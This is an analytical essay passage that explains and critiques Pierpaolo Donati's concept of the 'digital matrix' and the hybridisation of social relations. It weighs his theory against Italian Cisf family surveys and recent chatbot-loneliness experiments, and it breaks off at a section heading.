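# Pierpaolo Donati on the digital matrix and the hybridisation of society

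## What Donati means by the digital matrix

Pierpaolo Donati (born 1946) is an Italian sociologist, emeritus professor at the University of Bologna and a former president of the Italian Sociological Association. He founded a school of relational sociology, which holds that society consists of relations. Donati uses "digital matrix" to mean both digital technology and the way of seeing the world that he thinks comes with it. He argues that more and more of social life passes through the matrix, and that people pick up something of the way machines work. He calls this mixing hybridisation.

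Donati is concerned with what happens to people's lives with one another when new technologies change how they know things and how they communicate. Whether machines can think is a side issue for him. Carrigan (2024), in *The basic sociological problem of artificial intelligence*, quotes him as saying of the attempt to emulate the human mind that "this is not my problem".

### Relations as a reality of their own

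In *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking* (2021), Donati argues that society "is" relation, rather than something that has relations. He rejects the common-sense view that individuals exist first and then enter into relations, with society as the space that holds them all. An older passage from his *Relational Sociology*, which Carrigan (2012) reproduces, compares relations to air and food. A body cannot live without air, but it is more than air. Similarly, nobody can be a person without relations to others, and someone who lost all of them would also lose the relation with themselves.

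The word "relation" has two senses here, just as "association" can mean the act of joining together or the resulting club. A relation is both the interaction between two people and what that interaction produces between them. Sociologists call this product emergent because it arises from its parts but has properties that none of them has alone.

Donati (2019) points out in *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix* that good people who are fond of each other often still produce a bad relationship. For example, two sisters might look after their father, each kind and doing her share, and within a year barely be speaking. On Donati's account, neither sister is to blame. The relation between them went wrong, and neither had noticed it or taken care of it. He calls trust, cooperation and friendship relational goods, meaning benefits that exist only between people and that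 they can only produce together. The sisters have instead produced a relational evil. Once the coldness between them exists, it affects both whatever either one intends, which is hard to capture by describing each sister separately. This counts against the sceptic's view that the case comes down to two individuals' inattention and that talk of a separate reality adds nothing.

Donati takes his account of change, which he shares the term morphogenesis for, from Margaret Archer, the British sociologist with whom he wrote *The Relational Subject* (2015). People always live among positions and ideas that they did not choose, such as a job hierarchy, a school system or a religion, and that limit what they can do. They still act on one another, and what they do either reproduces the arrangement or alters it. The altered arrangement is the starting point of the next cycle. For Archer, the link between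 the arrangement and people's conduct is reflexivity, the inner conversation in which someone weighs their circumstances against what they care about. Donati instead puts the link in relational reflexivity, which is deliberation about the relation itself. One of the sisters, for example, may think long and honestly about her own duties without ever considering how the two of them are getting on.

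### The term and its two halves

Donati began writing about the digital matrix around 2017, in work on families. He set out the idea more fully in the 2019 chapter "The Digital Matrix and the Hybridisation of Society". Al-Amoudi and Lazega, who edited the volume, quote the chapter's definition of the matrix in *Digital society's techno-totalitarian matrix* as "the globalised symbolic code from which digital artefacts are created". A symbolic code is a set of symbols and the rules for using them to interpret the world. The artefacts are meant to help or replace human agency, which they do by mediating relations between people or making those relations unnecessary. For example, a video call mediates between a grandmother and her grandson, while a self-service till removes the exchange between customer and cashier.

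Donati's article on transcending the human, from the same year, adds a structural element to this cultural one: the digital matrix is also the whole complex of digital technologies. The 2021 chapter *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations* repeats both elements almost word for word and specifies that the complex contains computerised devices, methods, systems and electronic machines. Donati also insists that the matrix is more than a flow of messages, because digital exchanges can leave behind relatively stable structures with causal powers of their own. The sociologists he calls relationists, by contrast, see only passing transactions.

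Donati changes the wording in another chapter, in Carrigan and Porpora's *Post-Human Futures*. There the code governs the creation of technologies that enhance or replace human action, "radically changing social identities and relationships". The earlier versions are better because they leave open whether a given device changes anybody's identity. In this version the change is part of the definition, so no study of actual users could find otherwise.

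In the same chapter, Donati uses "Matrix Land" for the virtual reality environment in which he expects humanity to live, and "humanted" for the augmented human who emerges there. Both ideas return in *Being Human in a Virtual Society* (Donati, 2024), which collects much of this work. There he expects time and space to become illusions that depend on algorithms, and digital logic to replace analogue thinking. But he also allows in the introduction that today's technological society may turn out to be "a more advanced humanism". Another of his books, *Una cultura che trasforma il mondo* ("A culture that transforms the world"), deals with religion. According to Opus Dei's *C'è ancora un futuro per la cultura cristiana?* (2025), Donati wrote it in response to the question of whether Christian culture still has a future.

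Donati's image of the matrix draws heavily on *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humanity inside a simulated world and take energy from people's bodies. He quotes at length the speech in which Morpheus tells the hero, Neo, that the Matrix is everywhere, at work, in church and when he pays his taxes, and that he has lived since birth in a prison he cannot see or touch. Donati sets the science fiction aside but keeps the idea that the matrix is everywhere, along with the film's closing image of a world that turns out to be lines of green code. Al-Amoudi and Lazega go back further, to William Gibson's novels of the 1980s, where the matrix is an information network rather like the later World Wide Web. Gibson's matrix fits the structural half of Donati's definition better than the film's does.

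Donati rejects the contrast that *The Matrix* draws between a real world and a false one. He writes that the opposite of "real" is "fictitious" and the opposite of "digital" is "analogical", so a hacker's fake news story is digital and fictitious but still has real effects. This distinction is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with his account of Matrix Land, where people come to think that what once seemed real to them was an illusion.

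### Why "matrix": the work of a religion

Before Donati applied the word "matrix" to computers, he used it in the title of his 2010 book, *La matrice teologica della società* ("The theological matrix of society"). In his account, every great civilisation rests on a symbolic code concerned with ultimate realities. He calls this code theological, though he does not mean the dogmas of any particular faith, and he compares his usage with Max Weber's analysis of the religious roots of world cultures. Love is one of his examples. Everyone agrees that a couple needs it, but the couple learn what makes it love, and where it stands among other obligations, from a larger picture of what life is for.

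Like older matrices, the digital matrix supplies ultimate values, according to the 2021 chapter. The older view was that a supernatural reality had created and sustained the world. The digital matrix replaces this with the indefinite evolution of humanity and the cosmos. Donati illustrates these values with Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls the human being nature's "beautiful glitch".

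Harari's and Floridi's books are good evidence of what some intellectuals think about technology, but they don't show that the code behind a spreadsheet contains those values, or that a nurse who fills in an online rota absorbs them. A parish that streams Mass uses the same technology to serve a quite different ultimate value. Donati also writes that the digital matrix promotes a culture without teleology, that is, without any final purpose, which is hard to square with the idea that it plays the role of a religion. He could answer that endless improvement is itself an ultimate value. Many transhumanists would agree with him, but most people with a phone are not transhumanists.

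### The analogy with money

Donati uses an analogy with money to explain how a code for making devices could take over a whole culture. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons treated money as one of several generalised media by which people get others to act, alongside power, influence and commitment to values. Donati argues that in modern society the other media became instruments of money. He calls money the "G.O.D." ("generator of diversity") of that society, and gives the same title to the digital matrix in the society now emerging. The digital code is only an instrument, but on his account it makes instruments of the symbols people live by, such as life and death, justice and injustice, and good and bad. These pairs can be encoded as sequences of 0 and 1, which allow every gradation and combination, and the code then generates further symbols by itself.

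Money could do what Donati describes because price is a common measure. Once a field and a hospital bed both have a price, people can trade one against the other. Bits don't measure value in this way. A sermon and a shoe advertisement may each take up four megabytes, but nobody concludes that they are worth the same. Follower counts, star ratings and the scores that rank job applicants do resemble prices, since they put unlike things on one scale and people use them to make decisions. But they are design choices in particular programs. A company could drop them without changing the binary encoding, and often keeps them because they bring in money. Donati grants that money "still is" the generator of diversity in modern society, so it is unclear whether money is now supposed to be subordinate to the digital matrix or the matrix to money.

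Donati describes the takeover as a trend rather than a completed change ("Obviously, I am talking about a trend"). He accepts that several cultural matrices coexist in every society, above all in multicultural ones, and that the conflicts between them may grow sharper or more varied. But he maintains that the digital matrix has an intrinsic propensity to dominate, just as the culture of modernity pushed traditional cultures to the margins. The qualification is sensible, but it leaves the thesis so general that nothing could count against it. Donati could treat the fading of religious codes as evidence of the trend and their flourishing as coexistence. He doesn't say how to measure dominance or how long it should take to appear, so any test has to come from his narrower claims about families and workplaces.

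### One code, or many?

Al-Amoudi and Lazega write that Donati "posits" the existence and "relative unity" of the digital matrix. "Posits" is the right word, because he never demonstrates the unity.

Binary encoding, the obvious candidate for what all digital technologies share, is not a symbolic code by Donati's own definition, because a symbolic code includes rules for interpreting the world and binary encoding has none. The same eight bits can stand for a letter, a number or a shade of grey, depending on the program that reads them. Esposito, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, argues that systems like ChatGPT take part in communication without understanding any content, and that users make their own information out of what the systems produce. If that is right, a shared encoding does very little to determine what people will take a message to mean. Part of Donati's worry remains. Somebody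 has to choose the categories used to record a life in a database, and whatever fits none of them is left out, as also happened with paper forms.

Part of the problem is Donati's use of the word "binary". In *Transcending Modernity* he complains that modern society relies on a binary code, 0 or 1, freedom or control, which leaves out the relation, or what he calls the Third. He later wrote an article on this theme, *The Third (included) in the interdependence between the human and the social* (2023). The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that each social system sorts events by a two-valued distinction, as a court does with legal and illegal, and Donati writes that the digital matrix proceeds through precisely this kind of code. He is wrong, because a court's distinction has no middle value, while a string of bits can record as many as anyone likes. Donati himself relies on this property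 when he speaks of gradations. His criticism of either/or thinking may be sound, but it doesn't apply to computers just because both are called binary.

Donati also does not keep to one code. His chapter in Carrigan and Porpora's volume sets out three historical phases, with an analogical code before the matrix, a binary code during the transition, and a quantum code in the society that the matrix drives. The quantum code works with qubits, units of information that can be in a combination of 0 and 1 at once. *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations* describes today's internet as a "quantum network" that transmits qubits. This is wrong, because the internet carries ordinary bits, as pulses of light, radio waves and electrical signals, and quantum networks are still experimental. The error carries into Donati's account of hybridisation, which he describes as the contamination of relations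 that follow classical physics by virtual relations that follow quantum physics. Without the physics, this description is a metaphor for dealing with people who are not physically present.

A stronger case for unity would start with what the people who commission software want from it. Donati comes close to this when he writes that organisations following a digital logic pursue more opportunities for the sake of efficiency, with little regard to relations. The people who run banks, ministries and dating apps may well share that outlook. One could check by comparing a delivery company's software with a volunteer-run encyclopedia's. But this would be a thesis about management, and it wouldn't need a theory of 0 and 1.

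One remaining difficulty is that the term "digital matrix" covers both a culture and its machines. "The digital matrix changed this family" could mean that the children got phones, that a messaging program replaced talk at dinner, or that the parents came to believe in endless progress. Donati assigns software to culture and hardware to social structure, and says that hybridisation occurs when the two influence and reinforce each other. Showing that one influences the other requires telling them apart, which is why Archer's method separates structure from culture to see which changed first.

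Donati puts the labels on the two halves in the wrong place, so it is not enough for him to reply that he has labelled them and that a cycle of change may start from either. In his own account, a social structure is a stable connection between the positions of people in a relation. A program that draws up the shifts in a warehouse creates such a connection because it fixes who works when and under whom, so it is structure as well as software. An expensive phone is hardware, but many people buy it partly for what it signifies. The confusion most damages Donati's claim that innovation starts in the symbolic code, with culture first and machines after. Hardly any digital device works without a program, so if every program counts as culture, culture will come first in nearly every case.

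## How hybridisation works and what forms it takes

Donati defines hybridisation as the entangling of digital machines, and their ways of operating, with the human elements of social practices. A man who books a train ticket on his phone is only using a machine, but if he begins to rank his friends by how fast they reply, he has adopted a machine's way of operating, and he keeps it when the phone is off. Donati thinks that through repeated dealings with machines, people come to carry parts of the machines' logic of communication into their dealings with one another.

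Donati argues that human relations are exposed to hybridisation because they are open to the world. A machine stays within its own rules, whereas two friends can bring anything into their friendship, including habits learned from a screen. He also holds that technology changes the brain, relying on the British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who suggests that computer games and short messages threaten people's neurological makeup as they displace reading. His argument doesn't need such a large claim, because people pick up each other's phrases and manners without harm to the brain, and they could pick up a machine's in the same way.

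### One turn of the cycle

Technology can enter the morphogenetic cycle through either structure or culture. In the structural case, a robot arrives in a factory or a school class and changes people's positions relative to one another. Donati calls the new arrangement a structural hybrid, and it changes how people act on the culture around them. In the cultural case, people adopt new software and begin to interact differently. The resulting cultural hybrids alter people's agency, and people then change the structure. For example, parents might start using a messaging program and come to expect teachers to answer within the hour, so the school eventually hires someone to reply.

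In *Transcending Modernity*, Donati describes a cycle that starts in structure and has eight moments, T1 to T8. He mentions a robot in a school class but doesn't follow the example through the cycle, so the details here are invented. A primary school buys a robot that records nine-year-olds as they read aloud, corrects their mistakes and gives each child a level from one to ten. Until then, the weak readers read to a classmate who read well.

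At T1 the robot takes the classmate's place. During T2 and T3 the good readers stop being the helpers, the weak readers queue for the robot, and the teacher studies its reports instead of sitting with them. By T4 this is the normal arrangement, and everybody knows who is in the "robot group". The change then affects how the children see themselves. Sara used to be the girl who reads slowly but does all the voices, and at T5 she thinks of herself as a level three. During T6 and T7 the children compare levels at playtime and correct each other word by word, as the robot does. By T8 the class shares the idea that good reading means reading without mistakes, which is a cultural hybrid. The school might then group the children by level, which would begin a new cycle.

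Donati stresses that people are both passive and active in this process. Sara didn't choose the robot group, but she helps to spread the talk of levels. Her teacher may notice that nobody asks what the story is about any more, and have the children read to one another again on Fridays. The two sides of the cycle can fit together or clash. A boy who considers himself a great reader but is put in the robot group will feel the clash. The process doesn't have to end badly, since Donati allows for relational goods as well as relational evils. A shy child might practise with the robot and then dare to read to a friend.

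### The qubit error

Donati thinks the most relevant feature of the cycle is that human agency "dematerialises". He bases this on the mistaken claim that the internet transmits qubits, which he also makes in *Transcending Modernity*.

The cycle does not depend on qubits. Sara's level reaches the teacher's screen as ordinary bits, and the good readers still lose their role. A working quantum network would not change this, because the teacher would still read an ordinary number. If "dematerialise" is only a metaphor for contact at a distance, it also applies to letters and telephones, which came long before digital technology.

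The physics is no more helpful when Donati applies it to the mind. He refers to the political scientist Alexander Wendt's theory that consciousness is a large-scale quantum phenomenon, and to the sociologist Douglas Porpora's critical review of it. But if Wendt were right, the minds of two people at a kitchen table would be as quantum as those of two people online, so the theory can't support Donati's contrast between classical and quantum relations, and he would do better to drop the whole passage.

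### Real and fictitious, digital and analogue

Hybridisation also means blending the real with the fictitious and the digital with the analogue. Donati illustrates both distinctions with a hacker's fake news. The medium need not make much difference to the effects. If a false profile in a local councillor's name announces that the primary school will close, parents ring the school in a panic, as they would if they read the same lie in a leaflet.

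Donati combines two distinctions, analogue or digital and real or fictitious, to get four types of relation, and hybrids arise when people mix them. Face-to-face relations are analogue and real. What he calls "plays on relationships" are analogue and fictitious, and two colleagues who pretend to be a couple at a party might be an example. Digital relations that replace face-to-face ones count as real, while virtual simulations of a relationship are digital and fictitious. A man who slims his face with an app before posting his photograph on a dating site mixes several of these types, especially if he then meets someone from the site for dinner.

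Donati tells readers to separate the distinction between digital and analogue from the one between real and fictitious, but he doesn't keep them apart himself. He says that an analogical code implies a correspondence between a message and what is true. On that definition, a handwritten letter full of lies isn't analogue, and very little would fit his analogue and fictitious type. He also speaks of an analogue "principle of reality" and a fictitious "principle of digital virtuality", which joins the two distinctions again. It would be better to use "digital" and "analogue" only to describe the medium. A text from a sister to say that she has arrived safely is then digital and entirely real.

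The label for digital and real relations makes a similar mistake by describing them as replacing face-to-face ones. The scheme has no place for a grandmother who sees her grandson every Sunday and also calls him on Wednesdays, because her calls don't replace anything. The label should leave open whether digital contact replaces meetings or adds to them, since that is a question for research.

### Four paths between body, technology and other people

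Donati sees the human person as made up of three orders of reality. A person is a natural being with a body, a mind and a moral conscience; a user of technologies; and a social subject among other people. Hybridisation proceeds differently depending on which of these orders are involved.

Medical repair connects the natural being with technology. Doctors ask whether a device mends an organ or treats a disease, and usually overlook the patient's relations with other people. Donati associates this outlook with the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that a person is a being with a first-person perspective, able to think of a body and thoughts as its own. In her view, such a being needs a body, but artificial parts can replace the original ones. Donati objects that she ignores the person's relations. A cochlear implant helps a deaf girl hear, for example, but if her parents and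 friends use sign language, it may also change her relations with them. The objection is a fair warning to doctors, but it doesn't refute Baker's account of what makes someone a person, since the girl is still a person after the operation.

Technology can also connect with sociality while people disregard their bodies. Donati's example is the phrase "I do not use the blog; I am the blog". The blog began as a means of communicating and has become the blogger's norm for relating to others. Time shrinks to a series of separate communications, which leave out most of the person's bodily experience. Donati concludes that an AI has become part of the person's mind. This is a strange conclusion to draw about a blog, which is typically a series of posts that one person writes and others read. Novelists have identified with their books in much the same way, without anyone concluding that the printing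 press had become part of their minds.

Hybridisation does not occur when people relate to one another without technology. Donati mentions families of elderly people who use no digital devices, and voluntary groups that look after the poor without technological tools. But ordinarily all three orders meet, as they do in any institution or organisation. A hospital ward has patients' bodies, a computer that holds their records, and nurses who have to get on with each other. How far hybridisation goes there depends on the network of relations in which people act.

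These four kinds of case are not separate. Donati admits that medicine always has a social context, which people ignore, and a blogger always has a body. Medical repair and the blog are therefore both versions of the ordinary case, with one part ignored. For example, the same hearing aid is a medical device while a technician adjusts it and a social one when its wearer is at dinner.

Living without technology may not prevent hybridisation, because Donati's definition covers machines' ways of operating as well as machines, and ways of operating can spread by word of mouth. An old couple without a phone may still hear from their grandchildren how many "followers" a cousin has and begin to think of popularity as a number. If this doesn't count as hybridisation, then hybridisation depends on using devices, and the cultural half of the digital matrix has much less influence than he claims.

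### Five ways of reflecting on a machine

The same device can affect two people quite differently. Donati attributes this to the reflexivity they bring to it, and he distinguishes five modes of reflexivity. He gives a concrete example only for the dependent mode, but a running watch can illustrate all five. Anna runs with a club on Sundays, and her watch scores every run and shows the scores to the other members.

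- **Dependent:** Anna accepts the score as the measure of who she is and prefers to run with people whose scores are like hers. Donati's own example is people who identify with their Facebook profile. They "connect", he says, but a connection is not yet a social relationship.
- **Autonomous:** She uses the watch to time her run and forgets about it in the café afterwards.
- **Critical:** She notices that nobody talks on the runs any more, suggests leaving the watches at home every other Sunday, and later considers whether this has helped. Donati also calls this meta-reflexivity, because the person keeps redefining what the machine is for in the light of what has come of using it.
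- **Impeded:** She checks the watch every minute out of habit, and it never occurs to her to ask what it is doing to the club.
- **Fractured:** One week she trains for the score, the next she stays at home because a friend has beaten her, and the week after that she calls the scores nonsense. She couldn't tell the friend what she wants.

On Donati's account, how far hybridisation goes depends on the modes because the cycle works only through what people do. The watch can't change the club unless the runners do something differently. If they all take the scores as given, nothing interrupts the process, and they start to actively carry on a change they had passively accepted. Critical runners may keep their watches, so the club is still a hybrid, but they have some say in what kind.

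Donati adds that hybridisation also depends on what he calls the reflectivity of the network or organisation, roughly, how it acts back on the people in it. This condition deserves more attention than he gives it. If the club picks its relay team by score, Anna's doubts won't get her into the team. She can at least leave the club, whereas Sara has to stay in her class and may spend the year in the robot group even if she sees perfectly well what is wrong with the levels. In schools and workplaces, who controls the machine could matter more than anybody's inner conversation.

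### Identity and the humanted

In his chapter for Carrigan and Porpora's volume, Donati argues that identity forms in relations and relations form through identities. He wants sociologists to trace each in turn over time without conflating them. In the invented class, Sara's position among the other children changed first, then her idea of herself, and then how she treated the others. Describing her identity only as "relational" would leave out this order.

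He also denies that people are nothing but their relations. In *Transcending Modernity*, Donati warns that if a person were wholly reducible to relations, anyone who replaced those relations with technology could replace the person too. So hybridisation has a limit, because some part of Sara must remain that can object to being a level three. He describes this part as a substance or nature that is constituted by relations and evolves through them. The idea is not absurd, although it sounds as if relations made the thing that is supposed to be more than relations. Children, for example, learn their first language from other people and soon use it to disagree with them.

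Donati calls the person who emerges from hybridisation the "humanted", a contraction of "human augmented". His chapter in Carrigan and Porpora's volume describes three historical phases and places the humanted in the last. In the first, *Homo faber* designs machines and masters them as passive tools. In the second, the transition to the digital matrix, technologies become more intelligent and autonomous, and people's relations with them redefine the human being. In the third, the matrix drives society, and *Homo digitalis* has grown used to digital relations and takes on digital features from them. A person can therefore become a humanted through habit, without an implant.

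Despite the name, the humanted isn't necessarily better off. Donati says that an enhancement is human only if it is good for the person's relations as well as their performance. Suppose a husband's phone reminds him of his wife's birthday, orders the flowers and writes the card. He never forgets the date again, so by any simple measure he performs better as a husband. But when his wife finds out, she may feel that he has stopped thinking of her. If the reminder instead leads him to plan the day with her, the phone has enhanced the marriage.

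It is unclear who counts as humanted. If all three orders of reality already meet in every institution, most people in rich countries are hybrids to some degree, so either nearly everybody is humanted or there is a threshold that Donati doesn't give. People also took on features from their tools before the digital matrix. Whole populations learned punctuality from factory clocks, and Donati accepts that earlier instruments affected the people who used them. The growing autonomy of machines could still justify a new word, since a conversational program, unlike a clock, adapts its answers to the person using it. The idea of the humanted is therefore more plausible for people who talk to such programs every day than for the bloggers and Facebook users in his examples.

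### What would count against the scheme

The cycle rules out very little. It can start in structure or in culture, produce goods or evils, end in harmony or conflict, and affect some relations but not others. The observer partly decides whether it starts in structure or culture, since the robot in the class came with a program that already contained the idea of levels. Donati can say that the cycle has run its course if the robot changes the class, and that the children's reflexivity was autonomous if it doesn't. He clearly excludes only the idea, which hardly anybody holds, that a machine could change a culture without changing what anyone does.

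The claim about reflexivity is more promising, but it risks being true by definition. Donati describes dependent reflexivity as identifying with the digital code. If being highly hybridised means the same thing, dependent people are bound to be the most hybridised. He also describes impeded reflexivity as identifying with the machine, which makes the two modes hard to tell apart. An interviewer could distinguish them by asking Anna to defend her scores. Her reflexivity is dependent if she defends them with conviction, and impeded if she has never considered the question. The modes needn't be exclusive over a person's whole life, as long as researchers apply them to one person's use of one device at one time.

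To test this fairly, researchers could assess the children's reflexivity by interviewing them about the devices they already use, and note who helps whom with reading. They could then bring in the robot and look at the children's relations again after a year. Because the children would share a classroom and a teacher, differences between them would be easier to trace to their own ways of reflecting. Donati should expect those who question their devices to keep more of their habit of helping one another. If they end the year treating their classmates just as the dependent children do, reflexivity doesn't determine the degree of hybridisation, and he would have to look for the cause in how the school uses the robot.

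## What changes in families and organisations, and the evidence

In his 2017 work on families, Donati described the "hybridised family" as a wager. He meant a family whose structure and inner life come from mixing personal relations with those mediated by technology. Its members are "alone, together", a phrase from his 2019 chapter that Al-Amoudi and Lazega quote. Their relationships become private even inside the home, while their identities circulate publicly online.

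For example, a father might answer work messages on the sofa while, in the same room, his daughter posts a video of her new haircut and his son plays a game with a boy in another town. The daughter's followers see the haircut before her father does. But withdrawal and exposure don't have to go together. Another family might post a photograph of every meal and still talk throughout it, so the claims about withdrawal and exposure each need their own evidence.

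### The 2017 survey

Most of the survey evidence comes from the Centro Internazionale Studi Famiglia (Cisf), an Italian family research centre. For its 2017 report, to which Donati contributed, Cisf carried out 3,708 interviews with a representative national sample. Francesco Belletti, the centre's director, presents four degrees of hybridisation.

| Degree of hybridisation | Share | Typical members |
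|---|---|---|
| Marginal or excluded | 28.6% | Elderly people, alone or in couples |
| Moderately online | 13.4% | Mature adults with grown children |
| Decidedly online | 23.8% | Younger parents, on average with two children under 18 |
| Hybridised | 34.2% | Young single people and couples, many of them unmarried |

The four groups differ in age and household form at least as much as in their use of technology. The survey counts a person who lives alone as a family of one, but such a person cannot be "alone, together" with anyone at home, however much time they spend online. Donati's claim is about households like those in the third group, where parents and children live together. To separate the effects of hybridisation from those of age, researchers would have to compare heavy and light device use among similar households, such as couples in their thirties with two children.

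In 2017, Cisf also asked people to score statements about family life from 0 to 10. The statement that family members in the same room each use their own device scored 4.24, and the statement that devices had reduced time and occasions for talking together scored 4.22. Quarrels over the internet or smartphones scored lower, at 2.22 between parents and children and 1.63 between adults. Television, which Italian families had owned for decades, competed with conversation at dinner more than smartphones did. Eating dinner with the television on scored 6.49, compared with 2.54 for using a smartphone at dinner.

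The low scores for quarrels could mean that people have withdrawn into their own screens and have less to quarrel about, which would fit Donati's theory, but they could equally mean that the families are contented. The score for lost conversation is more useful, and suggests that respondents see a moderate loss. Belletti doesn't break the scores down by degree of hybridisation, so they don't show whether the hybridised families talk less than the others.

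The evidence that people's identities become public online is weaker. Willingly sharing what the family does online scored 2.26, while putting as little personal data online as possible scored 5.96. Few people seem eager to make their lives public, though they may reveal more than they realise.

The survey's best evidence of a change in family relations concerns digital skill. On the same scale, respondents rated their own digital competence at 5.49 and their children's at 7.67. The child was more skilled than the parent in 75.9% of families with little cultural capital and 58.0% of those with the most. When a mother needs her twelve-year-old to set up the bank's app, she temporarily becomes her child's pupil. Donati's cycle describes this kind of shift in positions, which can happen even if family members talk as much as before.

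### The trend to 2024

Stefano Pasta, an education researcher at the Catholic University in Milan, has followed the Cisf surveys since 2017. In *La "famiglia ibridata"* (2024), he argues that Donati's wager has proved right. In *Genitori zerosei anni e tecnologie tra percezione d'uso e datificazione* (2025), he and Rondonotti go further, saying that almost all Italian families with children are now hybridised.

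Pasta uses a different set of types, but two of the names are the same. Cisf asked people how often using digital media is a pleasure and how often it is a "necessary constraint", again on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores of 0 to 4 count as no and 6 to 10 as yes, and anyone who answered 5 to either question is excluded. The answers give four types, with these shares of the whole sample.

| Pasta's type | Pleasure | Constraint | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
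|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | No | No | 21.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Forced | No | Yes | 12.1% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Adapted | Yes | Yes | 48.7% | 76.5% | 48.6% |
| Hybridised | Yes | No | 17.6% | 8.7% | 36.9% |

The 2017 survey therefore produced two figures for the "hybridised", 34.2% and 17.6%, depending on the definition. Pasta's figure then halved in two years and quadrupled in the next five. It is hard to believe that the structure of Italian families changed that quickly, although people's moods can.

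The types are based on how people feel about their devices, which is a poor guide to hybridisation in Donati's sense. A man who enjoys his phone but leaves it in a drawer at dinner counts as hybridised. If he couldn't put it down, he might well report a constraint and count as adapted instead. Cisf also subtracts the pleasure score from the constraint score and describes anyone with a negative result as autonomous from digital media. Everybody in Pasta's hybridised group is therefore also autonomous. Donati expects the opposite, that hybridisation develops among people who depend on the machine and seldom reflect on it.

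The 2024 figures also count against a 2017 prediction by Donati, Belletti and Gili that hybridisation would increase with each younger generation. Only 24.7% of people aged 18 to 24 were hybridised on Pasta's measure, fewer than in the sample as a whole, and 65.6% were adapted. Pasta and Rondonotti accept that this seems to refute the prediction. It could also mean that young people have begun to notice the downsides of their phones, which would support Donati's hopes about reflexivity.

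Parents of children aged six or under are of special interest because their children are learning how people treat one another. Among these parents, the share who were hybridised rose from 16.4% in 2017 to 19.9% in 2024, and the share who were adapted rose from 62.9% to 72.3%. But the 2024 survey included only 136 such parents, so at most 27 were hybridised, and the small rise in their share could easily be chance. These parents seem to value technology more for practical help at home than for bringing people together. The share who chose "technology unites and helps social relations" fell from 24.0% in 2022 to 15.2% in 2024, while the share who said it makes family life easier rose from 36.8% to 43.5%.

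AI is already common in their homes. In 2024, 55.3% had a voice assistant such as Alexa, compared with 41.2% of the whole sample, and 42.1% said that someone at home had used ChatGPT or a similar program in the past month. Pasta's index of AI in the home adds up five such items, but two of them, robot cleaners and the remote control of appliances, heating or alarms, are unlikely to make a family grow apart.

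Pasta and Rondonotti cite a survey by Zaffaroni, Amadori and Mascheroni in which 43% of parents with a child under eight used a smart speaker to tell a bedtime story every day. The figure presumably refers to parents who owned a speaker, since only 47% of families with a child of up to eight had one. Even so, this is a clear case of a machine doing something that a parent used to do. The remaining question is whether the parent leaves the room or stays and listens with the child.

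### Do machines displace people?

Pasta and Rondonotti conclude that heavy use of AI at home does not replace or reduce family ties and friendships. Across the whole sample, people with little loneliness at home averaged 1.88 on the five-point index, and the loneliest averaged 1.27. However, the index also rises steeply with income and status. Prosperous families can afford more devices and perhaps more dinners with friends, and someone who lives alone has no one else at home to use ChatGPT. The figures count against the idea that AI and loneliness always go together, but they can't show how AI affects a given family.

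Donati offers even less support for the opposite conclusion. In the 2021 chapter he says that qualitative and quantitative research gives "some empirical evidence" of hybridisation, but he then lists mostly general assertions, such as that people sacrifice authentic relationships to digital ones and that digital relations remove the randomness that makes life interesting. He gives no samples or measurements. He supports the first assertion with the quotation "We expect more from technology and less from each other", which is close to the subtitle of *Alone Together*, a 2011 book by the American scholar Sherry Turkle, and is not a finding from her interviews.

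Experiments are a better test because people are assigned at random to use the machine or not. In 2025, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University randomly assigned 183 people to either chat by text with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships overall. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends, but they had not been randomly assigned to see it that way.

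Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, ran a larger trial in the same year. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning whether each person typed or spoke and what kind of conversation they had. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less. This looks like the displacement Donati fears, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one reduces contact with people.

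Guingrich and Graziano's result is therefore the better evidence on displacement, and it counts against Donati, though only for light use over three weeks. Neither experiment tests his more interesting claim, that people carry a machine's way of communicating into their relations with other people. Someone could see her friends as often as before but become impatient when they don't answer at once. Researchers could test this by recording conversations between friends before and after some of them use a chatbot for a few months.

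### Family warming and the relational family

By 2020 Donati was applying the term "hybridisation" to much more than devices. *L'opzione-famiglia in una società post-familiare* (Donati, 2020) describes a "family warming" that he compares to global warming. In his account, couples live together without marrying, parents have children through reproductive technology or surrogacy, and being a couple and being a parent become separate projects. He says that hybridisation now proceeds "by artificial or legal means" and could alter what he calls the family's genome, which consists of gift, reciprocity, the couple's sexuality, and having children or at least wanting them.

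This stretches the concept a long way. A new law on cohabitation involves neither a digital machine nor a machine's way of operating, so it isn't hybridisation as Donati defines it elsewhere. His conclusion to the same Cisf report (*Famiglia e nuove tecnologie*, 2020) also traces the changes in the family largely to the sexual revolution of the 1960s. If that is right, most of the warming began long before the digital matrix could have caused it.

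His alternative is the "relational family", in which men and women, and older and younger generations, treat trust, cooperation and reciprocity as a shared lifelong project. He says it need not copy the past, because the genome is not fixed and families can use new technologies. But he rejects the idea that any group of people who care for one another is a family. He points out that chimpanzees also care for one another, whereas human care involves reflection and intention. He also thinks individuals are too weak to build lasting relations without public support, and that social policy should recognise what different ways of living contribute to society.

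The Italian sociologist Chiara Saraceno takes a contrary view in her 2012 book *Coppie e famiglie*, whose subtitle means "It is not a question of nature". She argues that societies have defined the family in very different ways through their laws and customs, and that today's variety of families is part of that history. On this view, a same-sex couple with a child does not depart from a natural model, because there has never been a single model.

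Donati is right that different arrangements can give people different things. Two flatmates who nurse each other through the flu don't owe each other what parents owe a child, and a sociologist who calls both households families still has to describe the difference. But he doesn't show that the relational goods he values depend on the form he prefers. He counts adopted children as part of the classic family, so a biological tie can't be essential. If wanting children is enough for an infertile married couple, it is hard to see why a couple who have a child through a donor shouldn't also qualify. Researchers could look for trust and reciprocity in any household. Donati builds the couple's sexuality into the genome, which settles part of the question before anyone has looked, and Saraceno's view has the advantage of leaving it open.

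### The Ikea dismissal

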